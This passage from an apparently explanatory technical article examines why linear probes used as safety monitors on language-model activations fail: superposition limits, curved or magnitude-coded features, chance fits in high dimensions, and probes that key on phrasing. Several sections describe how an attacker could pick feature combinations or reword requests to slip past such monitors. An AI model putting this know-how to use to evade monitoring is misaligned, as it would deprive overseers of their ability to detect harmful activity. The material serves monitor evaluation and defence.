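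Even such a small error rate is a problem for someone who wants to read every feature at once. If all active features have value 1 and each probe's threshold is 0.5, about 690 of the million probes would wrongly report a feature as present, when only 100 features are. Raising the threshold to 0.7 cuts the false reports to about four, but the probes then miss about three of the 100 active features. An operator who monitors one feature sees far fewer errors, but if that feature signals a rare danger, most of the alarms can still be false.

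### What the probability refers to

Vompa's probability is taken over random feature directions. A trained model has only one set of directions, so a failure probability of 1 percent does not mean that its probes fail on 1 percent of inputs. If the average failure rate over random sets of directions is at most 1 percent, then at most one set in ten can fail on more than 10 percent of the possible combinations of active features. This does not protect against the attacker described earlier, who knows the directions and searches for combinations on which the probes fail.

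Training is also unlikely to produce independent random directions. *A Universal Vibe?* (2026) examined the decoder vectors of features for informal language that occur across several languages. At one layer, their average cosine with each other was 0.152, while their average absolute cosine with randomly chosen features was 0.0195. If ten features are active at value 1 and each has an overlap of 0.152 with a probe, they shift its score by a total of 1.5, about 30 times the typical shift calculated earlier for ten random directions. Related features tend to occur in the same text, so this case matters more in practice than its share of all combinations suggests.

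Sparse autoencoders give only an indirect view of these overlaps, because the results vary with dictionary size and training method. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) compared 22 directions associated with words beginning with "a" in a Gemini model. The median cosine was 0.144 in a dictionary of 32,768 entries but 0.008 in one of 131,072. *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) reports that standard sparse autoencoders trained on vision models learned mostly near-perpendicular directions, whereas a variant that selects features one after another learned many that clearly overlapped. Near-perpendicular dictionary entries may therefore partly reflect the autoencoder rather than the model.

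Vompa acknowledges that trained models need not meet the assumption of uniform directions, and that it is unknown how much language models use linear accessibility. One experiment tested whether more elaborate decoders recover more from real activation vectors. On the image model CLIP, adding repeated correction steps to a sparse autoencoder raised the share of variance it explained from 0.70 to 0.76. On the language model Qwen3-4B, the share stayed at 0.999 and the corrections gave no clear benefit. Replacing Qwen3-4B's activation vectors with the standard autoencoder's reconstructions raised its prediction loss by 0.100, while using the reconstructions after 16 corrections raised it by 0.132.

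The variant that selects features one after another reduced that increase to 0.041. Vompa attributes the difference to a few very large feature values in the language model, which this variant can subtract before looking for smaller ones. The experiment shows that the choice of decoder matters, but it didn't test whether a linear probe failed to detect any particular feature.

### Is it 920 dimensions against 20,000?

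For a million features with 100 active, Barin-Pacela and colleagues give about 920 dimensions for nonlinear recovery and about 20,000 for linear recovery. These figures come from setting k = 100 and m = 1,000,000 in k log(m/k) for nonlinear recovery and (k²/log k)·log(m/k) for linear recovery. They note that a typical width of 4,096 lies between the two.

Both formulas describe growth and leave out unknown constants. The figure of 920 was calculated with natural logarithms, and base 2 would give 1,330. Multiplying 920 by a constant of 4.5 would raise it above 4,096.

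The 20,000 figure also falls outside the range where the lower bound is proved. Garg and colleagues state the bound only for ε greater than √5·k^1.5/√m. With ten active features this threshold is 0.07, so the theorem covers ε = 0.5. With 100 active features it is 2.24, and a tolerance that large is meaningless because a probe that always returned 0 would never be wrong by more than 1. For the theorem to cover ε = 0.5 at k = 100, there must be more than 20 million features. Shi and colleagues restate the theorem more cautiously, for ε below ½, a sufficiently large number of features, and k growing no faster than log m.

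The theorem for binary features doesn't justify the figure. Its stated condition, k < √m, holds here, but the proof applies Alon's theorem to groups of about 2,500 features. For Alon's theorem to apply, 1/√2,500 would have to be smaller than 1/k, but it is 0.02 and 1/k is 0.01.

A simpler argument, using the same inequality as the Welch bound, still shows that 4,096 dimensions are too few for the uniform guarantee. The rank of any square matrix is at least the square of its diagonal sum divided by the sum of its squared entries. For ε = 0.5 and k = 100, each diagonal entry of M must exceed 0.5, and the absolute values of the 100 largest off-diagonal entries in each row must sum to less than 0.5. All but 99 of the off-diagonal entries in each row are therefore below 0.005 in absolute value.

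Dividing each row by its diagonal entry does not change the rank. After the division, the million small entries in each row are below 0.01, so their squares add up to at most 100. The diagonal entry contributes 1, and the 99 larger entries together contribute less than 1. The squares in each row therefore add up to less than 102, so d must be at least 1,000,000/102, or about 9,800.

Accounting for interference against an active feature gives a stronger result. If a row has many entries near 0.005, then 99 features together can lower an active feature's score by almost 0.5, so the diagonal entry has to be close to 1. This reduces the total to about 26.5 and raises the minimum width to about 37,700. Barin-Pacela and colleagues are therefore right that 4,096 dimensions are too few, but 20,000 would also be too few at this tolerance.

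### From the theorem to a safety monitor

Nobody has measured the true m and k of a language model's layer, so we don't know that models store too many features for linear probes to detect danger reliably. Researchers often choose the number of active entries in a sparse autoencoder (Vompa used 32 for the real models), so that number may not reflect the true k. The theorem also assumes that the activation vector is an exact sum of feature directions.

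If those assumptions hold and the layer is too narrow, some feature will have an error of at least ε on some input, but that feature need not be the one that matters for safety. One feature can have a dimension of its own, with all the others stored in the remaining d − 1, where they cannot interfere with it. Reserving 100 of 4,096 dimensions for safety-related features would raise the typical overlap among the rest only from 0.0156 to 0.0158.

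Training may not do this. Shi and colleagues describe a toy model by Scherlis and colleagues in which sufficiently important features receive their own dimensions, where importance means how much a feature affects the training loss. But an operator may care a great deal about a property that hardly affects how well the model predicts text.

Such protection would also have to be rare. The table argument applies to any subset of features that probes read accurately on every input. For k = 100, ε = 0.5 and d = 4,096, that subset must contain fewer than 14,000 of the million features. Without evidence that a model treats a safety-related feature specially, it would be unreasonable to assume that the feature is one of them.

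The lack of a uniform guarantee may still do little harm in practice. The theorem covers every combination of k features at any values from −1 to 1, and real text may be unable to produce many of those combinations. A monitor can also combine several tokens or layers, so it has more to work with than the d numbers in a single activation vector. Neither point is very reassuring if an attacker can try many prompts, because one misread input may be enough for the attack to succeed.

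The positive half of the theorem proves that suitable directions and probe vectors exist. It doesn't prove that training a language model produces those directions or that fitting a probe to labelled examples finds those vectors, so it doesn't certify a monitor either. A fitted probe can perform well on familiar combinations of features and fail on new ones. The responses that matter for a particular monitor are those to the features that accompany harmful requests and to the features an attacker could add. An operator can test these by varying the rest of a prompt while keeping the harmful request the same.

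## Present features that a linear probe misses

A linear probe can miss a feature that is present in an activation vector if the feature appears in a combination that the probe's training examples lacked. It can also miss a feature on familiar prompts if the network stores that feature along a curve, or in the size of a coordinate instead of its sign. Better training data fixes some of these failures, but others need a different kind of detector.

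### How a straight boundary bends

Barin-Pacela and colleagues illustrate the problem of unfamiliar combinations with three features in two dimensions, where at most two features are active at once. The arithmetic is simple if the three feature directions are 120 degrees apart, as in the superposition section. Suppose each active feature has a value between 0 and 1, and a monitor has to flag inputs in which the first feature exceeds 0.5.

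The boundary f₁ = 0.5 is a plane in the space of feature values, but its position in activation space depends on which other feature is active. If the second feature is active, the boundary is the line of points 0.5a₁ + f₂a₂, which starts at (0.5, 0) and runs in the direction of a₂. If the third is active, the line starts at the same point and runs in the direction of a₃. The boundary is therefore a V with its corner at (0.5, 0). The layer has lost no information, because with at most two features active, each point in activation space corresponds to exactly one set of feature values. But a linear probe's boundary is straight, so it can follow only one arm of the V.

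Suppose the training data pairs the first feature with the second, and the second with the third, but never the first with the third. A probe with w = (1, 0.58) and a threshold of 0.5 classifies all of this data correctly. Its scores for the three features are 1, 0 and −1. The negative score causes no errors in training because it only lowers the scores of inputs that should score low anyway.

The score on the missing pair is f₁ − f₃. An input with f₁ = 0.9 and f₃ = 0.6 scores 0.3, so the monitor misses it. If both values are uniformly random between 0 and 1, the monitor misses 75 percent of the cases it should flag.

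Adding the missing pair to the training data solves only part of the problem. The three directions sum to zero, so a probe's responses to them must also sum to zero. If it responds to the first feature with strength 1, its responses to the other two sum to −1. The best compromise is a response of −0.5 to each of them and a threshold of 0.25. The probe still misclassifies 12.5 percent of the inputs in which the first feature is active.

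### Companion features

A probe can learn the wrong feature even when the features' directions don't overlap. Suppose all the harmful training examples use slang, none of the harmless ones do, and the feature directions a_harmful and a_slang are perpendicular unit vectors. If everything else is equally common in both groups, the difference between their average activation vectors is a_harmful + a_slang. A probe along that difference gives a harmless request in slang the same score as a harmful request in formal language.

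A perfect linear probe exists in this case, and training can find it once the data include formal harmful requests and harmless slang. In the V-shaped case, no amount of data produces a perfect linear probe. If a probe fails on a new combination, the operator should therefore first add that combination to the training data, then try a nonlinear detector if the failures continue.

### The held-out-combination experiment

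Barin-Pacela and colleagues tested larger cases with synthetic activation vectors built from random directions, so they knew every feature's true value. Ten features were active at a time, and the label again recorded whether the first feature exceeded 0.5. When the first feature was active, the other active features all came from the first half of the feature list in the training data and from the second half in the test data. Every feature appeared somewhere in the training data, but those from the second half appeared only in examples where the first feature was inactive.

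The first feature was active in every test example and exceeded 0.5 in about half of them, so guessing would give an accuracy of about 0.5. The researchers varied the number of features from 50 to 10,000 and compared linear probes with SAEs and with a sparse solver similar to basis pursuit. For each activation vector x, the solver looks for the list of feature values h that minimises

½‖x − Ah‖² + λ(|h₁| + … + |h_m|)

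Unlike basis pursuit, this method allows small errors in reconstructing x. It solves the problem from scratch for every vector, so a combination of features that never occurred in training is no harder than a familiar one, as long as the directions in A are correct.

When the solver was given the true directions, a classifier using its output had an accuracy of about 0.97 on the new combinations at every size. When the solver learned the directions from data, the classifier's accuracy was 0.92 with up to 500 features, compared with 0.83 for the linear probe. With more features, the solver failed to learn the directions, and the classifier was less accurate than the probe. At 5,000 features, the learned directions had an average cosine of only about 0.25 with the true ones.

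The size of the gap depends on the setting. In a separate experiment with 100 features in 47 dimensions, the solver with learned directions reached 0.88 and the linear probe 0.68. The task is harder than detecting whether a feature is present at all, because the values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so one in ten lies within 0.05 of the boundary.

These results show that the linear probe used only part of the information that was present. The solver is not a ready replacement for the probe in a language-model monitor, because it would have to learn the model's directions, and learned directions stopped being useful at feature counts well below what a language model may have.

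With 10,000 features, linear estimates of the feature values had an average correlation of less than 0.1 with the true values. The linear probe, which only had to predict the labelled feature, still had an AUROC of about 0.93 on new combinations.

SAEs did worse. An SAE computes its entries with a fixed encoder, fitted to the feature combinations in its training data. With 5,000 features, ten of them active, a standard SAE activated about 120 entries, and only about 1 percent of those matched an active feature. In a variant that always activates a fixed number of entries, about 3 percent of the activated entries did. In the 100-feature experiment, SAEs remained less accurate than the linear probe even with 100,000 training examples.

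### The same methods on language models

Barin-Pacela and colleagues then compared the methods on activation vectors from two language models, Gemma-2-2B and the much smaller Pythia-70M. They used eight text-classification datasets, whose tasks included identifying a person's occupation from a biography and the sentiment of a product review. The table gives average test accuracy in percent.

| Model | Sparse solver, learned directions | Linear probe | SAE |
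|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 95.79 | 95.62 | 94.63 |
| Pythia-70M | 92.38 | 92.21 | 92.21 |

On Gemma-2-2B, the sparse solver beat the SAE on all eight datasets and the linear probe on six. It made about 4 percent fewer errors than the probe. The SAE beat the linear probe only on classifying news articles, by 0.07 percentage points.

None of these tests withheld a combination of concepts. According to the paper, no public benchmark does so for natural language. The ranking matches that of the smaller synthetic experiments, but we can't tell from it whether linear probes on language models fail on new combinations, or whether a sparse solver would help if they did.

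The SAE's lack of an advantage is not very surprising, because the SAE computes its entries from the activation vector and can't add information to it. The entries can make information easier to read, but training also leaves some of it out. Shi and colleagues point out that a frequently active feature incurs the sparsity penalty on many inputs, so leaving it out of the dictionary may lower the SAE's training loss. A linear probe on the original vector can still use the feature.

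Barin-Pacela and colleagues also cite a 2025 study by Kantamneni and colleagues in which linear probes outperformed SAEs on data from new distributions. They argue that such results show a weakness of SAEs, not that linear probes are sufficient. Their synthetic experiments support this reading, since the solver with the true directions outperformed both methods. Still, the linear probe is the better default for someone choosing between the two today.

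### Predicting which combinations will fail

No operator can test every combination, so it would help to know which ones are risky. Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Concept Search*, used overlaps between concept directions to predict which combinations a language model itself would get wrong. For n directions, their score is

max_i (1/n) Σ_{j≠i} |cos(a_i, a_j)|

For two concepts, this is half the absolute cosine between them.

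One test used two-step questions, such as the birth year of the author of *1984*. The researchers kept only questions for which the model could answer each step separately, in this example by naming the author and giving George Orwell's birth year. They took the last token's activation vector for each single-step question, subtracted the average vector for that type of prompt, and computed the overlap between the two results. In Llama-3.2-3B, accuracy was lower on questions with higher overlap, with a correlation of −0.855 when the questions were grouped by overlap. Averaging within groups removes much of the noise, so overlap is a less reliable guide to any single question.

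In another test, three models had to state facts in different languages. Overlap between the vector for the English question and the directions typical of the target language predicted errors better than the baseline for every language in every model, except Chinese in Qwen2.5-14B. Lu and colleagues suggest that this model's bilingual training lets it represent facts directly in Chinese.

Some other difficulty could be causing the overlap. In small networks trained on artificial commands such as "jump twice", the researchers ruled out two such causes, command length and how often words occurred together in training. The predictions also relied partly on combined inputs, because the researchers used a 10 percent validation set to choose which layer to read.

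The study measured the model's errors but did not test probes. A probe on the same layer is subject to the same overlaps, so the score might also predict where the probe fails. An operator could check this with little effort by computing the overlap between the harmful feature's direction and the directions of many topics, then testing the probe on the topics with the largest overlaps first.

### Days of the week on a circle

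The features discussed so far each have one direction. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found features in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B that need two directions. Both models arrange the days of the week in order around one circle and the months around another.

The paper calls a feature irreducible if no rotation or shift of its axes splits it into two features that are either statistically independent or never occur together. A location is reducible if latitude and longitude vary independently. Position on a circle is irreducible because fixing one coordinate leaves at most two possible values for the other.

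To test whether models use the circles, Engels and colleagues gave them prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 weekday questions and 125 of 144 month questions correctly. They then moved the activation vector to another day's position on the circle and set the rest of the vector to its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the layer's whole activation vector did. As Shi and colleagues note, this shows that the circle is sufficient when the rest of the layer carries no information about the question. It doesn't show that the model normally computes with the circle.

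A circle may also arise from simpler parts. The toy network described earlier placed the months in a circle by compressing twelve correlated one-dimensional features. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* found curved shapes in the activation values of small groups of SAE entries, without using the entries' directions. Those shapes came only from which entries tend to be active together. The number of dimensions in the underlying feature is therefore still in dispute, but a linear probe is applied to the same circle either way.

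The probe divides the circle with a straight line, so it can pick out any run of consecutive days. If the circle has radius 1 and w points towards Monday, Monday scores 1 and its neighbours score 0.62, so a threshold of 0.8 isolates Monday. No linear probe in this plane can pick out just Monday, Wednesday and Friday, because they aren't consecutive. If we number the days from 0 to 6, the best linear prediction of the number explains only 66 percent of its variance, mainly because it can't reproduce the jump from 6 back to 0.

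### Reading a curve with straight lines

A smooth curve or surface inside a larger space is a manifold. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) found curved arrangements for age, temperature and colour in Llama-3.1-8B. Moving an activation vector gradually from one value to another also changed the model's answers gradually.

Curvature sometimes helps a linear probe. Suppose a layer stores a quantity t between −1 and 1 along a straight line, and the monitor has to flag values between −0.5 and 0.5. A linear probe can't do this with a single threshold. If the layer instead stores t on the curve (t, t²), a probe with w = (0, −1) gives a score of −t², so a threshold of −0.25 flags exactly those values.

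Modell (2026), in *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition*, gives the general rule. Let z be the value of a concept, such as a year, and write the part of the activation vector that depends on z as

φ(z) = u₁f₁(z) + u₂f₂(z) + … + u_r f_r(z)

where the u's are fixed directions and the f's are functions of z. A linear probe's score is then a weighted sum of these functions, plus whatever the rest of the vector adds. The shape of the curve therefore determines exactly which functions of the concept a linear probe can read.

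An ordinary probe starts with one function, such as the year itself, and fits w and b to it. Modell's method fits the function f along with w and b. It minimises the average of (f(z) − ⟨w, x⟩ − b)², with f scaled to mean 0 and variance 1 so that it can't be zero everywhere. A penalty discourages functions that change direction sharply. The method then repeats the search, requiring each new function to be uncorrelated with those already found.

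Modell applied this to Llama 2-7B's activation vectors for 29,503 songs, films and books from 1950 to 2020. The most readable function was close to the year itself. Combinations of the first five functions roughly separated the decades, with test R² between 0.34 and 0.44. A linear probe can therefore pick out a decade in the middle of the range, but with a lot of noise. Adding vectors along the fitted curve also shifted the release dates the model gave, so the curve affects the model's behaviour. The method needs a known concept with labelled values, and Modell estimates that the largest models may require tens of thousands of examples.

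*Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models* (2026) uses a simpler method for quantities with ordered values. It averages the activation vectors for each value and counts how many directions it takes to explain 90 percent of the variation among the averages. One direction suggests a straight line, and several suggest a curve. But averaging hides how widely individual inputs scatter around the curve, which matters because a monitor has to classify individual inputs.

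### Searching without labels

Operators can't label a feature they haven't thought of. Engels and colleagues therefore searched for circles by grouping SAE entries with similar directions. They then reconstructed the activation vectors from one group at a time and examined the resulting shapes.

Bhalla and colleagues show that an SAE can represent a curve with a few entries whose directions span the whole curve, or with many entries that each respond to a short stretch. Real SAEs did some of both. An entry that appears to detect temperature may therefore respond to only a narrow range of temperatures, and a monitor built on it would miss the rest.

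The search uses the pattern of activity instead of the directions. It records only whether each entry is active, then fits an Ising model, which assigns every pair of entries a coupling. The coupling is positive if the two tend to be active together and negative if one tends to be inactive when the other is active. Entries for different stretches of a curve often have negative couplings, so strong couplings of either sign can reveal a group that belongs together. On synthetic data, this method recovered the original shapes without labels.

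*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2026) studied a counting task and found that a set of separate features and a continuous curve can sometimes be equivalent descriptions of the same computation. The separate features are easier to discover without supervision, but they split the computation into many small pieces. To cover the whole concept, a monitor has to track the group, because any one feature covers only part of it.

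### Two features on one axis

A network can also store two features on the same axis, using the sign of a coordinate for one and its size for the other. Suppose the coordinate v is positive when the first feature is present and negative when it is absent. Its size is 2 when the second feature is present and 1 when it is absent. The four combinations give the values −2, −1, 1 and 2.

A linear probe with its threshold at 0 classifies the first feature perfectly. The second feature is present at −2 and 2 and absent at the points between them. If all four combinations of the two features are equally common, a linear probe for the second has an AUROC of exactly 0.5, the same as guessing. Logistic regression that starts at w = 0 stays there because the gradient contributions from the positive and negative sides cancel.

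The score v² identifies the second feature perfectly, since it is 4 when the feature is present and 1 when it is absent. A researcher who looked only at the linear probe's AUROC might wrongly conclude that the layer doesn't contain the feature. The linear probe is also more useful than its AUROC suggests, because a threshold of 1.5 on v catches half of the cases where the feature is present, with no false alarms. A second probe pointing the opposite way catches the other half.

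In *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds*, Dooms, Wiggins and colleagues (2026) built autoencoders that use squared scores of this type. A linear detector divides the space into two sides, whereas a squared score, ⟨w, x⟩², measures how far x lies from a plane through the origin, regardless of side. Adding two squared scores gives ellipses, and subtracting one from the other gives a detector for vectors that are large along one direction and small along another. These autoencoders need no labels, so they can find shapes that nobody specified in advance.

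Squared scores don't depend on a coordinate's sign, because x and −x score the same. A detector for both sign and magnitude needs linear and squared terms, and a full set of squared terms, including pairwise products, has about 8.4 million coefficients at d = 4,096. In practice, such a detector has to use only a few directions, which the researcher must find first.

Squared detectors are also less selective than a comparison at equal thresholds suggests. Dooms and colleagues prove that for random unit vectors, ⟨w, x⟩² exceeds a fixed threshold exponentially less often than ⟨w, x⟩ does as the number of dimensions grows. But squaring a number between 0 and 1 makes it smaller, so a threshold of 0.5 on the square is a threshold of about 0.71 on |⟨w, x⟩|. If the squared detector instead accepts every vector with |⟨w, x⟩| above 0.5, it responds twice as often as a linear detector with a threshold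 of 0.5.

### Do language models hide features in this way?

There is less evidence for features stored in a vector's magnitude than for circular features. *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) cites work by Csordás and colleagues that found "onion-like" features in recurrent networks trained on synthetic tasks. Unlike a circle, which lies in a plane, these features do not lie in any low-dimensional linear subspace.

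*A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (2026) tested whether Llama, Qwen and Gemma models store information about concepts in the overall length of their activation vectors. Rescaling every vector to length 1 barely changed the accuracy of linear probes, and probes that used only the length performed close to chance, so the models stored little information about the tested concepts in the length. The experiment doesn't rule out features stored in the size of one coordinate, because rescaling the whole vector largely preserves the difference between a large coordinate and a small one.

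There is also reason to expect language models to favour directions, because their output layer is linear. *Why Linear Interpretability Works* (2026) trained small networks on modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap around like hours on a clock. Networks with a nonlinear output layer reached about 95 percent accuracy, but a linear probe on the same activation vectors reached only about 20 percent. In some runs the network arranged the numbers in a circle anyway, and the linear probe then succeeded. The paper concludes that a linear output layer pushes a network towards features that linear probes can read.

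Language models end in a linear output layer, so this argument applies to information that determines the next token. It is weaker for a safety-related feature in a middle layer, because later layers can process that feature nonlinearly. In the example above, two neurons computing ReLU(v − 1.5) and ReLU(−v − 1.5) are enough to turn the size of v into a linear feature.

We don't know how common such features are. Dooms and colleagues call shapes with several dimensions highly prevalent. Bhalla and colleagues argue that curved features are ubiquitous, but they chose concepts that vary continuously and wrote prompts in which little else changed. Their results show that curved features exist but don't measure what share of all features are curved. Bhalla and colleagues also describe the word "manifold" as "partly convention" and "partly hope".

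Apollo Research's *SAE feature geometry is outside the superposition hypothesis* argues that many more multi-dimensional features remain to be found. Superposition explains why feature directions overlap, but not why the days of the week should be in order. The post suggests a streetlight effect, in which researchers found circles because two-dimensional shapes are easy to plot and earlier work on modular arithmetic had led them to look for circles. Engels and colleagues were less sure. They could not tell whether they had found so few because their method was weak, because most such features have more than two dimensions, or because few exist.

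The good benchmark results of linear probes are compatible with either view. Most monitors only have to detect whether something is present or exceeds some level, and a straight boundary can often do that even when the representations lie on a curve, as it did for Modell's release dates. Benchmarks also test concepts that people have already named and labelled.

An operator can check whether a particular monitor has this problem by training a linear probe and a small nonlinear probe on the same labelled vectors. If the nonlinear probe does much better on new examples, the linear one is missing information that the layer contains. If they do equally well, the linear probe is adequate for that kind of data, but both may still fail on combinations that the data left out.

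## What a probe's accuracy shows in thousands of dimensions

A probe can also fail in the opposite way, by classifying its training examples perfectly even when the labels are unrelated to the activation vectors. A probe with thousands of adjustable weights can almost always separate a few thousand examples by label along some direction.

### Counting the labellings a probe can fit

Suppose we label each of n activation vectors harmful or harmless. There are 2ⁿ ways to do this. Cover (1964), in *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units*, counted how many of them a linear rule can reproduce without error, and he published the result in a journal in 1965. For a probe with d weights and a constant term, Cover's theorem gives

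C(n, d) = 2·[binom(n−1, 0) + binom(n−1, 1) + … + binom(n−1, d)]

where binom(n−1, i) is the number of ways to choose i items from n − 1. The points must be in general position, which means that no three lie on a line, no four lie in a plane, and so on up to the dimension of the space. For three points in a plane, the formula gives all eight labellings. For four points it gives 14 of 16. If the four points form a square, the two exceptions are the labellings that put opposite corners in the same class.

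Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, gives a short proof by adding one point at a time. Every labelling that a probe could already fit can be extended to the new point in at least one way, and in both ways if some error-free boundary passes through the point, because shifting that boundary slightly can put the point on either side. Requiring the boundary to pass through a given point removes one dimension, so this happens for C(n, d−1) labellings. Therefore C(n+1, d) = C(n, d) + C(n, d−1), and repeating this step gives the formula.

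Dividing by 2ⁿ gives the share of labellings that a probe can fit. This share equals the chance of getting at most d heads in n − 1 tosses of a fair coin. For d = 4,096 and 4,097 examples, there are only 4,096 tosses, so the chance is 1 and a probe can fit any labelling. For 8,194 examples, there are 8,193 tosses, and by symmetry the chance is exactly one half. The share falls abruptly around this point, from about 98.5 percent for 8,000 examples to 1.2 percent for 8,400.

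Perfect training accuracy on a few thousand examples is therefore no evidence that a layer stores the feature, because random labels would give the same result. Points that are not in general position are harder to fit. *Statistical learning theory of structured data* (Pastore, Rotondo and colleagues, 2020) notes that if the points lie in a smaller subspace, the theorem applies with that subspace's dimension in place of d. Real activation vectors may vary very little in many directions, in which case a probe needs enormous weights to fit arbitrary labels.

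Cover also asked how many examples it takes to determine the label of a new point. 4,096 or fewer are never enough, because the new point brings the total to at most 4,097, and a probe can fit any labelling of that many points. One error-free probe therefore labels the new point harmful and another labels it harmless. For labellings drawn at random from those a probe can fit, Cover's formula implies that about a third of new points are still ambiguous with 16,400 examples, and a tenth with 45,000. Fewer are ambiguous in practice than the formula implies, because similar examples cluster and training methods tend to place the boundary in the middle of the gap between the classes.

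### When easy separation helps

The same geometry helps someone who wants to single out one point. *Stochastic Separation Theorems* (Gorban and Tyukin, 2017) shows that if 2.7 million points are drawn uniformly from a ball in 100 dimensions, then with probability above 0.99 each point has a linear rule that separates it from all the others. Separating one point is far easier than fitting arbitrary labels, which Cover's theorem guarantees for only 101 points in 100 dimensions.

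The rule needs no training because the probe vector is the point itself. The other points are nearly perpendicular to it, so they score much lower.

Grechuk, Gorban and Tyukin (2020), in *General stochastic separation theorems with optimal bounds*, extended the result to less regular data. They centre the data and rescale them to have equal variance in every direction. A point x then counts as separable from a set if ⟨x, y⟩ < α⟨x, x⟩ for every y in the set, where α is a threshold between ½ and 1. For any one y, every x that fails this test lies in a ball of radius 1/(2α).

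Their basic theorem assumes that all the data lie inside a ball of radius 1, which rules out extreme outliers. It also assumes that the probability density of x is at most C/rᵈ times the uniform density, where C is a constant and r is between 1/(2α) and 1, so no very small region can hold much of the probability. The other points can be anywhere in the ball. The chance that x fails against at least one of N points is then at most N·C/(2rα)ᵈ.

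For α = 0.8, r = 0.75 and C = 1, this bound is N/1.2ᵈ. In 100 dimensions, it guarantees with 99 percent probability that a random point is separable from about 828,000 others. In 50 dimensions the number falls to 91, and in 10 it is below one. Grechuk and colleagues stress that the relevant dimension is the one in which the data vary, which can be much smaller than the length of the vector.

They propose using such rules to correct an AI system's individual errors without retraining it. An operator who discovers a missed attack could block its activation vector without causing false alarms on the stored harmless cases. But the rule would block little besides that attack. With α = 0.8, if a reworded attack's rescaled vector has the same length as the original's, the rule blocks it only when the cosine between the two vectors is at least 0.8. Requests on one topic may also cluster in a small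 region, contrary to the second assumption, and the rule could then block harmless requests too.

### Guarding against chance fits

The most important safeguard is to test the probe on examples not used in training. For a fixed probe and n independent test cases, Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that the true error rate exceeds the measured one by more than t to exp(−2nt²), whatever the number of dimensions. With 1,000 test cases, we can be 95 percent confident that the true error rate is at most 3.9 percentage points above the measured one. If a researcher tries 32 layers and reports the best result on the same test cases, the margin grows to 5.7 points, so it's better to choose the layer using separate data.

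Another common check is to shuffle the labels and train the probe again. *To See or To Please* (2026) did this with 1,000 activation vectors from each of three models that process images and text. Average accuracy on held-out examples was between 0.478 and 0.486, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing, while probes trained on the real labels reached at least 0.99. On the three-class task in *Knowing Before Answering* (2026), shuffling reduced accuracy from 0.69–0.91 to about 0.33.

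These results are less reassuring than they seem. No probe can predict coin tosses on new examples, however many dimensions it has, so we should expect a score near chance. A higher score would reveal a leak, such as copies of the same prompt in both the training and test data. The check can't detect that a probe tracks the wrong property.

In 2019, Hewitt and Liang introduced control tasks, which are more demanding. They gave each word the same random label wherever it occurred, so a probe could succeed on new sentences by memorising words. The gap between the probe's accuracy on the real task and on the control task measured how far it went beyond memorising. An equivalent for safety probes would be to give each prompt template a random label and test on new prompts built from the same templates.

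Using fewer dimensions also limits how well a probe can fit labels by chance. As one of its controls, *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) projected activation vectors onto 64 random directions. A probe with 64 inputs and a constant term is guaranteed to fit arbitrary labels for at most 65 examples.

Regularisation keeps all the dimensions but adds a penalty for large weights, usually proportional to the squared length of w. Suppose the two classes differ by 2 along a shared direction, while one example differs from the others by only 0.02 along a separate direction. A score difference of 2 requires a weight of 1 along the shared direction but 100 along the separate one, where the penalty is 10,000 times larger. Regularisation therefore makes a probe less likely to memorise small peculiarities, but no less likely to use prompt format. It may even favour format if format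 produces a larger difference than harm does.

Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, tested probes that had so few positive examples that they could easily fit the training data by chance. They trained spam detectors on one to ten spam emails and 1,750 ordinary ones, and dishonesty detectors on one to ten dishonest answers and 340 honest ones. The extra negative examples raised the average held-out AUROC of the five best probes by 0.045 for spam and 0.055 for dishonesty, compared with training on equal numbers of each class. Cover's theorem gives the number of labellings a probe could fit, which doesn't imply that a sensible training method will find a useless direction. Tyagi and Heimersheim caution that spam is a simple concept for a language model. On text messages, which were not in the training data, the extra negative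 examples slightly reduced the share of spam caught at a 1 percent false-positive rate.

A direction computed as the difference between the two class averages leaves less room for overfitting, since no step adjusts the weights to individual errors, but it can still classify its training examples well when their labels are random. Each training example is part of its own class average, so its inner product with itself pushes its score towards the correct side. For random vectors in d dimensions with n examples per class, this push is √(d/(2n)) times the standard deviation of the scores. With d = 4,096 and 1,000 examples per class, it is 1.43 standard deviations, so the probe classifies about 92 percent of its training examples correctly. Its accuracy on new examples is 50 percent.

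With real labels, whether fitted linear probes or mean-difference directions work better depends on how much the test data differ from the training data. *Geometry-Lite* (Sim and Park, 2026) compared the two methods on nine language models and seven safety benchmarks, combining scores from all layers. On new prompts from the same benchmarks, fitted linear probes had an average AUROC of 0.954, against 0.911 for mean-difference directions. When a whole benchmark was left out of training, methods based on class averages performed more reliably on the hardest of the omitted benchmarks.

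Too few examples can also make a probe miss information that is present. *Before the Choice* (2026) used control tasks to check whether its probes were sensitive enough in 5,376 dimensions, and the score on one control rose from 0.394 with about 218 training cases to 0.752 with 852. With enough labels, neither problem remains serious. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) trained truthfulness probes on up to a million labels, far more than a linear probe could fit by chance. On the same layer, the average AUROC of small neural networks was 0.001 to 0.004 lower than that of linear probes.

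### Probes that follow phrasing or format

More labels don't help if the harmful examples share a companion feature, like the slang in the earlier example. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, trained probes on Gemma, Llama and Qwen models to separate malicious requests from ordinary ones. The probes were more than 98 percent accurate on new prompts from the same datasets, but they caught between 0 and 43 percent of the malicious prompts in two datasets they weren't trained on.

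Wang and colleagues tested what the probes had learned by having GPT-4o replace the harmful content of malicious prompts with something harmless while keeping the sentence structure. "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes still flagged between 63 and 92 percent of these harmless prompts. When GPT-4o also changed the phrasing, the probes correctly classified at least 83 percent of the prompts as harmless. The probes also flagged 40 to 80 percent of harmless questions containing alarming words, such as how to kill a Python process.

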